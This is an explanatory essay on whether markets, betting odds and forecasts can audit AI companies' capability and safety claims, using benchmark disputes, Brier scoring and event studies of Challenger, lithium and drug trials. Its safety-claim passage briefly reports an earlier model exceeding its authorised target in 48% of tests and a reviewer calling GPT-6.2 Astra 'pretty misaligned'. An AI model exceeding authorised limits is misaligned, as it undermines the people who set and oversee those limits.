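# Can markets and bettors check what AI companies claim about their models?

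## What it would mean for a price to check a company's claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies usually publish claims about their models on the day of release. A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do, such as a test score, a rank or a described skill. A safety claim is a statement about how unlikely a model is to cause harm or how well its safeguards work. Customers, investors and regulators act on both, often before anyone outside the company has had time to test them. Share prices, bond yields, betting odds and public forecasts move around the time of a release, and some people treat those moves as an independent judgment of the company's claims.

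A market price could plausibly check a company's claim because it combines the opinions of many traders with money at stake, a few of whom may know things the public does not. Traders who think a claim is overstated can profit by selling before everyone else finds out. Whether an outsider could detect the overstatement from the price depends on what the company claimed, who could check it, and what the traders stood to gain. Throughout, "overstatement" means a claim stronger than the evidence an independent tester would find under the usual conditions.

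### Five kinds of claim

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains five kinds of claims, which differ a good deal in who can verify them. The times below are rough.

| Kind of claim | Example from the announcement | Who can check it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 | The organisation that runs the test, or anyone with the model if the questions are public | Hours to weeks |
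| Rank against rivals | The world's "most intelligent" model | Testers who run all the rivals under the same settings | Days to weeks |
| Described ability | Fills in online forms, updates customer records | Customers, on their own work | Weeks to months |
| Release date or promise | Access for paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days" | Anyone | On the promised date |
| Safety | Exceeded its authorised target in 0% of test cases, against 48% for an earlier model | The developer, and outsiders to whom it gives access | Months, years or never |

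Test scores are the easiest of these to verify, but testers may examine a different version from the one customers get. When OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, measured 75.7% on the first test in the series, and 87.5% for a configuration that used 172 times as much computing. According to an update to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI released o3 the following April and confirmed that it was a different version, so the original score, though accurate, was for a model that customers could not buy.

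Ranks depend on settings as well as models. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first when run at maximum effort, but that the leading models tied at one setting lower. Mowshowitz also described the benchmark graphs in OpenAI's announcement as "somewhat selected", which is normal for a launch and leaves each number correct.

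A claim that a model can do a task often doesn't specify how reliably. A model that fills in a form correctly once can fill in forms, but a customer who needs it to work 999 times in 1,000 will learn whether it does only by using it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model was impressive but that the robustness of its abilities was the key unknown. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics had not. A company can also leave out a result, so that there is no figure to check for overstatement. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026), OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically useful work.

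Anyone can check a promise about a date once the date arrives, but until then the best evidence is inside the company. Safety claims are the hardest to check. OpenAI itself built the evaluation behind its 0% figure, and a model that never misbehaves in a few hundred trials may still misbehave once in a thousand uses. Outside assessments can also disagree. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra 37.6% on its alignment measure, four times the previous best, but Mowshowitz, who reported that score, judged the model "pretty misaligned" from how it behaved in use.

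### A true score that can mislead

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize calibrated the games on members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

A language model needs software around it, called a harness, to play. The harness passes the model each new position and determines what it remembers from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider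 Adapter, and OpenAI's announcement led with the higher score.

The gap persisted in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter, the first model to do so, and 70.3% on the standard setup. This time the perfect score came from ARC Prize, and the launch graphs that Mowshowitz lists for GPT-6.2 cover other tests. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of models and scores, lists only the 100.00% score for GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-3.

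Both numbers are right, but someone who hears "100%" and assumes the standard setup will be off by almost 30 points and will rank the companies in the wrong order. The *Results* table puts GPT-6.2 above Claude Fable 5.2, which has 97.72%, but Faisal put Fable 5.2 first on the standard setup, with 81.2%.

OpenAI has a reasonable case against treating the lower figure as the honest one. In July 2026 its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which, The Decoder explained, discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) presented a rerun that retained the reasoning and compressed old context. ARC Prize replied that a uniform setup keeps comparisons fair. By September it had decided to publish both results with labels, because the first compares models through one minimal interface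 and the second measures how well a model performs with the tools its maker built for it. A customer who uses those tools may care more about the second.

Neither side's argument justifies comparing Astra's 99.9%, scored with an adapter, to Sol's 7.8%, scored without one, because the gain came partly from the software. But The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the software's role. In ARC Prize's provider-neutral testing, which used no adapter, Astra still scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%.

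The outcome of a bet on such a claim depends on the setup. The answer to "Did GPT-6.2 Astra solve ARC-AGI-3?" is yes under one setup and no under the other, so a bet needs a resolution rule, the text that specifies which source, date and setting will settle it. The definition of overstatement is also ambiguous here, because it refers to "the usual conditions" and ARC-AGI-3 now has two sets of them.

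### The signals, and how to grade a forecast

People look to four signals for evidence about AI claims. A share price is what investors will pay for a small part of a company, and it reflects the profits they expect it to make. A bond yield is the yearly return to someone who buys a bond at today's price and holds it until repayment. Yields on government bonds depend on expected growth, inflation and interest rates across a whole economy. A betting contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%. A forecasting platform, such as Metaculus, combines probability estimates from people who need not stake money.

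Betting contracts and forecasting platforms produce probabilities, and there are standard ways to grade those. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. Another is the Brier score. In the notation of the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, if *f* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the score for *N* forecasts is the average squared gap:

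Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.2 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, while one who gave it 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25.

Squaring the error removes any reward for misstating a forecast. If someone believes that an event has probability *p* and announces *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². The slope of this score with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when they announce the probability they believe.

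For reference, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* uses a score of 0.086 for superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. A forecaster would earn the same score by giving a 71% chance to every event that happened and a 29% chance to every event that did not.

Good calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecaster can check companies' claims. If 30% of AI companies' claims are overstated, a forecaster who gives every claim a 30% chance of being overstated is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, but the forecasts don't separate the bad claims from the good. Scores from small samples can also mislead. Entropic Thoughts' *Brier Score* describes a forecaster whose long-run average is 0.21 but who scores 0.16 in a 30-question competition through luck alone. AI companies make few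 big, cleanly testable claims in a year, so a platform or market could look skilled at judging them for quite a while without being so.

### Four conditions for an audit

A signal has to meet four conditions before it can serve as an audit of a particular claim.

1. Its payoff depends on the claim being true.
2. Some of the people trading or forecasting have evidence that did not come from the company.
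3. It moves before the truth is otherwise known.
4. Someone can later score it against the truth.

Share prices depend only loosely on whether a company's claim is true. A company's profits depend on demand, costs and competitors as well as on whether a test score was right, and an exaggeration that customers believe may even raise profits for a time. Government bond prices are less connected still, since they could plausibly respond to the prospect of AI changing the whole economy, but hardly to one company's rank. Betting contracts can come much closer because the claim can be written into their terms. But a contract that pays if ARC Prize lists a score above 99% depends only on the listing, so it pays the same amount whether or not the score misleads people.

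The second condition is that traders have evidence that doesn't come from the company's own announcements. If a thousand traders have read only the launch page, their combined opinion is based only on what the company wrote there. Testers, customers with early access and some employees have independent evidence. But if Marcus is right about who gets early access, the first outsiders with evidence are also the most inclined to like what they see, and employees may be breaking a rule when they trade.

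When a claim is easy to check, the answer often comes out too soon for a price to add anything. The Next Web reported that ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day of the launch, so a fall in price the next morning could not have added to what the foundation's website already showed about the standard score. An early warning would be most useful for safety claims, but the truth about them may come so late that no one can ever say whether the warning was correct. The third and fourth conditions are therefore in tension, and the best candidates for a market audit are claims that outsiders will settle, by a known rule, some weeks or months after the company makes them.

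### Prices respond to surprise

Even a signal that met all four conditions would need careful reading, because prices move in response to the difference between the news and what investors expected. Investors trade on their expectations beforehand, so the price already reflects the part of an announcement they expected.

Suppose a company's shares rise 0.1% for each percentage point by which its reported test score exceeds what investors expected, and fall 0.1% for each point by which it falls short. Investors expect 95%. If the company truthfully reports 90%, the shares fall 0.5%. If the true score is 80% but the company reports 95%, the shares don't move, because investors expected that score. If it instead reports 99%, the shares rise 0.4% and stay up until someone exposes the false figure.

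The real scores show that an impressive result can be only a small surprise. ARC Prize lists GPT-6 at 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, so GPT-6.2's 100.00% in November was 0.05 points higher. The standard score, which fewer people quote, rose by 7.6 points.

Investors who suspect companies of exaggerating may also discount every claim in advance. An honest company's shares are then undervalued, and an ordinary exaggeration does not lower the share price because investors had already allowed for it. Researchers who study announcements try to isolate the surprise by computing an abnormal return, the part of a share's price movement that the wider market does not explain. This removes the effect of a bad day on the stock exchange, but it does not show what investors had expected the company to say.

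### How much a price fall should change one's mind

A fall in the price after an announcement may still be some evidence that the claim was overstated. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the fall should raise the probability of overstatement. Suppose that 30% of claims are overstated, and that the developer's share price falls after 60% of overstated claims and 40% of accurate ones, since accurate claims can also disappoint. These figures are illustrative, and fairly favorable to the market as a check.

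Out of 100 claims, 30 are overstated, and the price falls after 18 of them. The other 70 are accurate, and the price falls after 28 of those. That makes 46 falls, of which 18 follow an overstated claim:

P(overstated | fall) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 39%

An observer who sees the price fall should raise the probability that the claim is inaccurate from 30% to about 39%, which still leaves the claim more likely accurate than not. If the price does not fall, the probability of inaccuracy drops to 0.12 / 0.54, or about 22%. Making these adjustments for every claim would lower a forecaster's expected Brier score only from 0.21, the score for a flat 30% forecast, to about 0.203. Over 30 claims, chance variation in the scores would be much larger than that difference.

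How much a fall should raise the probability that a claim is overstated depends on how much more common falls are after overstated claims than after accurate ones. Here the rates are 60% and 40%, a ratio of 1.5. Raising the probability from 30% to 90% would take a ratio of 21, such as 84% against 4%. Eight independent falls, each with a ratio of 1.5, would also be enough in principle, but independent signals are hard to find. If a share price, a betting contract and a public forecast all drop on the same afternoon, they have probably responded to the same news and should count as little more than one signal.

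## How event studies work and what they revealed before AI

An event study is a statistical method that measures how far a price moved around a dated event, beyond the move expected anyway. Economists have applied it to mergers, earnings reports, accidents and drug trials, so there was already a long record of what information share prices do and don't reflect before AI companies began announcing models. The arithmetic is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, but choosing the dates and deciding what a price move means are harder.

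### The calculation

The standard procedure goes back to a 1969 paper on share splits by the economist Eugene Fama and three colleagues. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, lays it out for students in steps much like these:

1. Pick the event and the day on which investors first learned of it. The days over which to measure the reaction form the event window.
2. Take a run of earlier days, the estimation window, and fit a straight line to the share's returns on those days: *R* = *a* + *b* × *Rm*. Here *R* is the share's return, *Rm* is the return of the whole market, *b* is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and *a* is its average return on a day when the market stands still. Economists call this line the market model.
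3. For each day in the event window, subtract the return that the line predicts from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return: *AR* = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *Rm*).
4. Add up the abnormal returns over the event window to get the cumulative abnormal return, *CAR*.
5. Compare the total with ordinary noise: *t* = *CAR* / (*s* × √*L*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the abnormal returns in the estimation window and *L* is the number of days in the event window.

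Chance alone produces a *t* above about 2 or below about -2 roughly one time in 20, and researchers usually call such a result statistically significant.

For example, a share might move 1.1 times as much as the market (*b* = 1.1), with no drift of its own (*a* = 0) and daily noise of 1.5%. On the day of an announcement, the market falls 0.5% and the share falls 7.7%. The model predicts a return of 1.1 × −0.5% = −0.55%, so the abnormal return is −7.7% + 0.55% = −7.15%, and *t* = −7.15 / 1.5 ≈ −4.8. If daily noise followed a bell curve, an abnormal return that large would occur about twice in a million days. Real share prices have more extreme days than a bell curve allows, but chance would still be an unlikely explanation for this fall.

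The formula contains a square root because independent daily errors partly cancel, so noise grows more slowly than the number of days. If a researcher measures the same share over ten days, and the other nine abnormal returns sum to zero, the total is still −7.15% but the noise rises to 1.5% × √10 ≈ 4.7%. The *t* shrinks to −1.5, so an obvious effect can no longer be distinguished from noise because the window is too wide.

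The choice of model matters less over a day or two. *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* (Singh, Rocafort and colleagues, 2022) predicted normal returns from five market factors, then repeated the work with the one-factor market model and with a plain average of past returns. All three methods gave similar results.

### Small effects on large companies

If an announcement's true effect is 0.2% and the share has the same 1.5% noise, the expected *t* is 0.13. For a company worth $4 trillion, that effect amounts to $8 billion. But a researcher using the conventional threshold would detect it only about 5.2% of the time, barely above the test's 5% false alarm rate when there is no effect.

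An effect would have to be about 4.2% for a study of one event to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Averaging over many events reduces the noise, but detecting a 0.2% effect with the same probability would take about 440 independent events, far more than the number of major models any AI developer has released. A study of one launch by a very large company can therefore find no significant reaction whether investors thought the news was unimportant or worth several billion dollars.

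Drug trials show how much a company's size affects its share price's reaction to news. Singh and colleagues recount that in May 2020 Moderna's shares rose 35% in a day on interim results from a phase 1 trial of its Covid vaccine, the early stage that mainly tests safety. Pfizer's rose only 9.2% on interim results from phase 3, the large final stage, even though its evidence was stronger, presumably because it had many other products to sell. Across the study's whole sample, other things equal, the shares of early-stage biotechnology companies moved 8.3 percentage points more on the day of a result than those of the largest drug companies.

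Small samples of large companies therefore give imprecise estimates. Hwang (2013), in *Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds*, studied announcements about 24 drugs at large companies. The median abnormal return on the day of the 16 positive announcements was 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.3% to 13.4%.

### Leaks, other news and overlapping windows

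News often reaches some traders before the official date. If the share in the example had already lost 5 of its 7.15 percentage points during the previous week, it would fall only 2.15% on the announcement day, with a *t* of −1.4, and a researcher might conclude that investors didn't care. If the leak started even earlier, the resulting price changes would fall in the estimation window and be counted as part of the share's normal behaviour. Singh and colleagues guarded against this by leaving a gap between the estimation window and the event window.

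Their data also show that the measured effect depends heavily on which of a drug trial's several plausible event dates is used. For trials that missed their main goal, the sponsor's shares fell 1.97% on average on the day results first appeared, but only 0.20% on the day researchers examined the last patient.

The method also counts price moves caused by other news in the window as part of the event's effect. If a company announces a new model and its quarterly profits on the same afternoon, its share price reflects both, and no formula can separate the two effects. Shorter windows reduce the problem but miss slow reactions.

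Overlapping windows cause a less visible error. If two announcements come three days apart and each has a five-day window, some days count twice, and the study has less evidence than its number of events suggests. Counting each company as separate evidence causes the same problem when many companies react to one event. If ten shares each have independent noise of 1.5%, their average has noise of 0.47%. If their abnormal returns have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the noise is 0.91%, and a researcher who assumes independence will report a *t* almost twice as large as it should be. A placebo-date test, which runs the same calculation on dates when nothing happened, can expose this kind of mistake.

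### The Challenger disaster

The best-known success for share prices followed the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. The disaster suits an event study because it was unexpected, its time is known to the minute, and the three contractors later found blameless serve as a control group. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) compared the day's return for each of the four main contractors with its average over the previous three months.

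| Contractor | Role | Return that day | Distance from average, in standard deviations | Share of sales to NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | −11.86% | 6.49 | 18.23% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −3.25% | 1.89 | 10.95% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −2.48% | 1.42 | 11.86% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −2.14% | 1.63 | 8.53% |

Two weeks later the physicist Richard Feynman showed publicly that the rubber seals in Thiokol's boosters lost their resilience in the cold. The presidential commission reported in June that the seals had caused the accident, so investors had marked down the right company on the first afternoon.

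Thiokol's greater dependence on the shuttle, which meant any delay to the programme would hurt it most, seems to explain only part of its price fall. Maloney and Mulherin tested this explanation with the sales figures in the last column and found that lost NASA business alone should have produced a fall of about 4.5%. The remaining fall of more than 7 percentage points is hard to explain unless investors were assigning blame.

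They also compared the $200 million that Thiokol lost in market value with what the accident eventually cost it: $7 million in settlements, $10 million forfeited to NASA, roughly $40 million in profit given up on repairs, and $150 million in profit on a later contract it stopped bidding for. The total is close to $200 million. This match is weaker evidence than the fall itself, because the two largest items assume a 10% profit margin. At the time, analysts at several brokerages thought the shares had fallen too far.

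It took a while for Thiokol's shares to show the largest fall. The New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them at 11:52, when sell orders overwhelmed buy orders, while the other three companies' shares kept trading and fell by between 5% and 8.5% at their lowest. Thiokol's first trade after the halt, at 12:36, was 6.0% below its price at 11:30. Martin Marietta, which made the fuel tank, was then down 8.1%, so someone who ranked the four companies by price drop would have blamed the tank. By 1 p.m. Thiokol had fallen further than Martin Marietta. Maloney and Mulherin regard the halt itself as the first sign that traders had identified the culprit, which is reasonable, but an observer watching only prices would have missed it.

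How the information got into the market is still unclear. Engineers at Thiokol had recommended postponing the launch that morning, and people at NASA had worried about the seals for years. Maloney and Mulherin searched the records of insider trades and found none in Thiokol that day, although low-ranking engineers did not have to report theirs. Traders also had little to gain. Everyone who sold Thiokol between the explosion and the halt avoided losses of about $114,000 in total, and a trader who bought the other three on their way down would have made 0.53% by the close, on a day when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, rose 1.13%. Traders may simply have made an educated guess. By the next morning, the *Chicago Sun-Times* had published speculation about the boosters.

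Thiokol's share price showed no sign of the danger before the accident. Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading in the company's shares on earlier launch days, and on the morning of the disaster the shares were slightly up. Some people knew that the seals were dangerous in the cold, and the company's value depended on the seals, but the price did not reflect the risk until the shuttle exploded. The price was therefore no help in checking a safety claim before the failure, when the check was needed.

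### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US military, wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb. Colleagues who knew would not tell him. He looked up the producers of the likely metals in a government yearbook and followed their share prices. He correctly picked lithium because shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply while the others had not. RAND suppressed his memo on the exercise, so *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructed it from old prices.

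Newhard found that Lithium Corporation's share price rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before 1 March 1954, when the United States first tested a bomb with solid lithium fuel. The shares gained another 28% in March, against 2.3% for the Dow, and ended the year up 461%. Shares in the producers of beryllium, thorium and thallium rose 61% to 64% that year.

These are raw returns, without a market model or a test of significance, and other explanations are possible. Newhard's timeline includes a *Wall Street Journal* report of 28 January 1954 that described lithium as the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb, so from then on investors could have learned of its role from a newspaper. Lithium was also selling well for use in greases, ceramics and air conditioning. In November 1953 the company had reported nine-month profits of $113,071, up from $16,446 a year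 earlier, an increase that would lift most small companies' shares.

Struby ran the formal test that Alchian never did, using January to July 1953 as the estimation window and the rest of that year as the event window. With a plain average as the estimate of normal returns, Lithium Corporation's cumulative abnormal return became statistically significant in mid-November and stayed so, apart from one dip, until mid-December. The result is fragile. With the market model and weekly data, only one week remained significant, although daily data gave stronger results. Ending the estimation window in June instead of July weakened the weekly result from the 5% level to the 10% level. When Struby added data from after the bomb tests to the estimate of normal returns, the cumulative abnormal return was mostly insignificant until the end of March 1954.

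The last change matters because the share's *b* rose from 0.42 before the event window to 1.42 after it, so the estimate of a normal return depends on which period the researcher uses. Struby points out that failing to find significance doesn't prove that nothing happened, and a share that multiplies in value is worth noticing whatever its *t*-statistic. But the significant returns came shortly before the strong earnings report of 30 November, so traders may have learned of the profits early and known nothing about the bomb. The Thiokol evidence is much stronger.

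### A cancer drug and a new name

Prices have moved just as sharply without any new information. EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, had the rights to two drugs that cut off the blood supply to tumours. In November 1997 the journal *Nature* published striking results in mice, newspapers covered them, and the shares rose 28% to $15.25. By Friday, 1 May 1998, the shares had fallen back to about $12.

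That Sunday *The New York Times* put EntreMed's cancer drugs on its front page and quoted the Nobel laureate James Watson as saying that the scientist behind them would cure cancer in two years. On Monday EntreMed's shares reached $85 and closed at $51.81. CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998) put the gain at 330%, or $509 million in market value, and noted that a commercial drug could be more than a decade away. In the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, EntreMed's finance chief said that the New York Times article had moved the shares and that there were no new scientific findings.

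An event study would correctly report an enormous abnormal return here, because millions of people heard about the drugs that Monday. The *t*-statistic measures how unusual the price move was, not whether the news was true or even new. A researcher who checked whether the price had quickly returned to its old level would have found that it had not, since the shares still closed above $30 over the following three weeks.

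The people who made money seem to have understood other investors better than they understood tumours. *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that investors on internet message boards correctly predicted that a front-page story would send the shares sharply up the next morning. The National Association of Science Writers (1998) relayed reports that Harvard scientists had bought shares because of what they heard the lead researcher say, then sold them on Monday. If those reports are right, some of the best-informed shareholders were selling, and the price still quadrupled. According to Medical Economics, trading rose from fewer than 20,000 shares on the Friday to more than 23 million on the Monday, although only about 12 million shares existed and directors held a third of those.

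Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that changed their names to include ".com" during the internet boom. They found cumulative abnormal returns of around 74% over the ten days surrounding the announcement, and the gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet. The gain showed no sign of reversing afterwards, so the usual test for an overreaction, which looks for prices drifting back down, did not detect one.

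*What's in a name.com?* (Lee, 2001) found larger gains for name changes that came with other strategic moves than for cosmetic ones, so investors were apparently telling the two apart to some extent. But prices rose on average across all the announcements, and later events suggest that investors were following a fashion. On a personal research page, Rau describes a follow-up study in which, after the crash of 2000, shares rose when companies took ".com" out of their names.

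### What separates the hits from the misses

One difference is who held the relevant knowledge and how much weight they had in the market. Engineers and officials knew about the seals, and traders on the exchange floor could find out who was worried. The scientists who understood EntreMed's mouse results accounted for a tiny part of the trading on a day when almost twice as many shares changed hands as existed. Private knowledge doesn't help a market price a stock accurately if the people who have it can't trade enough to move the price.

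How directly a fact affects a company's profits only partly explains whether investors price it correctly. The link was strong for Thiokol and Lithium Corporation, but it was even stronger for EntreMed, whose whole value depended on whether the drugs would work in people, and EntreMed's price was still wrong. A direct link to profit makes investors care about the answer but doesn't help them work it out. The lack of a link does help explain the ".com" result, because the announcement contained no fact about profits for investors to get right or wrong.

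When a claim will be checked seems to matter most. An investigation into Challenger was certain, and President Reagan appointed the commission within a week. Anyone who bought Thiokol in the belief that the boosters were sound could expect an answer within months. Someone who thought EntreMed overpriced at $50 might have had to wait ten years for proof, while enthusiastic buyers pushed the price higher. A sceptic facing such a wait does better to stay out, and the price then reflects the opinions of the remaining traders. Nobody had scheduled a check for the ".com" companies.

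An AI developer's announcement can resemble either group. If the developer says a model will do a company's bookkeeping, customers will find out within a few billing cycles whether that is true. A claim that the model brings human-level AI closer is much like a report of a cure for cancer in mice.

### Were the successes picked with hindsight?

People tell the Challenger and lithium stories because the answers turned out to be right. There were four possible contractors and four possible metals, so a random guess would be right one time in four in each case, and one time in 16 in both. If economists had looked at 20 such mysteries, they could expect about five correct answers by chance, and the 15 wrong ones would not have become famous.

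Faulty memory can also make the evidence look stronger than it was. Alchian recalled decades later that the lithium shares had risen to about $13 by December 1953. In Newhard's records, they ended that year at $5.125 and first passed $13 in late March 1954, after the test. A researcher who already knows the answer can also, without meaning to, choose the time window that supports it. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

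Selection is a weaker objection to the Challenger case than to the lithium case. It can explain why a famous case points to the right company, but any company's share price would rarely fall by six and a half standard deviations by chance, and the three control firms address the most obvious alternative explanation. Maloney and Mulherin also cite earlier research by Mitchell and Maloney, which started from a type of event, airline crashes, rather than a single famous case, and likewise found that share prices were good indicators of fault.

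The same complaint applies to EntreMed and the ".com" companies, because economists wrote about these cases for their absurdity. A better test needs a sample chosen by a rule, before anyone checked whether the prices were right. Betting markets on whether published experiments will replicate provide such a sample. For share prices, the best available sample is drug trials.

### What drug trials add

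Drug trials should be a good test of whether share prices can help check a company's claims. A small drug company's value can depend on one trial, and the result will later test the company's claim that its product works. As with an AI company's claim, the question is whether the share price shows, before the result comes out, that someone knows the claim is wrong.

Canadian researchers looked at 59 phase 3 trials of cancer drugs, of which 23 succeeded and 36 failed. In the 120 trading days before a good result, the sponsor's shares rose 13.7% on average, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cancer drug trials and company stock go up (and down)* (2011). Before a bad result they fell 0.7%, according to International Business Times' *Before Negative Clinical Trial Announcements, Stock Prices Dip*. The gap suggests that some information reached the market early, either because it leaked or because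 skilful outsiders worked it out. An earlier study, *Biotechnology stock prices before public announcements* (2000), looked for indirect signs of insider trading around 98 products. According to Singh and colleagues, it found evidence that insider trading was common.

But stock prices mainly reflected early knowledge of good news. They fell by less than 1% over the nearly six months before the failures, which gives little warning to someone looking for overstated claims.

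The absence of a rise is also evidence, but weak evidence for any single company. If a biotechnology share has daily noise of 3%, an assumption made for illustration, the noise over 120 days adds up to about 33%. The gap of 14.4 points between successes and failures is then less than half a standard deviation. An investor who predicted failure for all 59 trials would have been right 61% of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve, also using the share price in the best possible way would raise that to about 63%.

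Singh and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 13,807 trials by 379 companies between 2000 and 2020, and found no significant abnormal return on the day before the results came out. This is consistent with the Canadian finding, because a leak that affects the price over months moves it very little on any one day. There may also be little to leak until the end of a double-blind trial, where neither patients nor researchers know who receives the drug.

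On the day itself, the shares rose 0.46% on average when a trial met its main goal and fell 1.97% when it did not. The imbalance gives a rough idea of what investors had expected. Let *V* be the difference that the result makes to the share price, and *p* the chance of success that investors have already priced in. Good news then raises the price by (1 − *p*) × *V*, and bad news lowers it by *p* × *V*. Dividing the fall by the sum of the two moves gives

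*p* = 1.97 / (1.97 + 0.46) ≈ 0.81

By this calculation, investors gave the average trial about an 81% chance of success before the announcements. The figure is approximate because it treats the companies that failed as similar to those that succeeded. Small companies, whose shares move most, may well have failed more often. A high *p* would be reasonable if most trials succeed. But if investors had been able to identify the trials that were about to fail, they would have sold those shares beforehand, and the prices would have fallen little when the bad news came out.

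## Share prices around AI model releases

When a drug trial fails, the share price of the company that ran it falls. Most AI releases could not be judged this way because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose announcements attracted the most attention, were privately owned. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026, and OpenAI was not listed at the time of the releases discussed here. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are listed, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so even a badly exaggerated claim about a model may hardly affect their profits.

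Investors and researchers have therefore watched other companies' shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Fast Becoming a Whale in Stock Market It Has Shunned* (2025) describes one week in which OpenAI raised the share prices of Shopify and Etsy by adding a purchase button to ChatGPT, then unsettled Atlassian and other software companies with a blog post about tools it used internally. In the version carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), a portfolio strategist said that news about OpenAI's products helps investors assess everyone else, "even though we can't play OpenAI directly".

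### What each kind of proxy can reveal

| Proxy | Example | What moves its price | Why it is a poor check on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner or part-owner | Microsoft, for OpenAI | Profits from the stake and from selling the model | The stake is a small part of the company |
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Demand for computing | A good model that needs fewer chips may lower the price |
| Rival | Alphabet, for OpenAI | Lost customers, or a bigger market for everyone | The two effects have opposite signs |
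| Business customer | Companies whose staff could use the model | Expected savings | Small gains spread over hundreds of companies |
| Company the model might displace | Thomson Reuters | Expected loss of business | Investors may be thinking of later models |

When a stake in an AI developer is a small part of a listed company's value, a new model may barely move the company's share price. In October 2025, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, and Microsoft was worth about $4 trillion. If a new model raised OpenAI's value by 5%, the stake would gain $6.75 billion and Microsoft's shares would rise 0.17%. With daily noise of 1.5% in the share price, a study of one event would almost never detect a rise that small.

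Shares in a company at risk can move much further, but their price reflects both how likely investors think a claim is to be true and how much damage they expect if it is. Suppose investors think a new legal tool has a 60% chance of working as advertised and would cost a legal publisher 40% of its value if it did. The publisher's shares should fall by 0.6 × 40% = 24%. They would also fall by 24% if investors thought the tool had only a 30% chance of working but would cost the publisher 80% of its value. An outsider can't tell from the fall alone whether investors think the claim is probably true or think it is unlikely but would be very damaging if true.

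### Anthropic's first days on the stock exchange

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share, with trading to begin on the Nasdaq the next day. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), the company had planned to charge $70 to $78, and the final price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May.

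Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above their IPO price, while American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By the afternoon of 23 November they had fallen to $85.58, although other AI shares were soaring because Nvidia's board had brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) attributed the fall to the prospect of more shares coming onto the market and investors' worries about how Anthropic is governed. Seven trading days later the shares closed at $119.68, 40% above their 23 November low.

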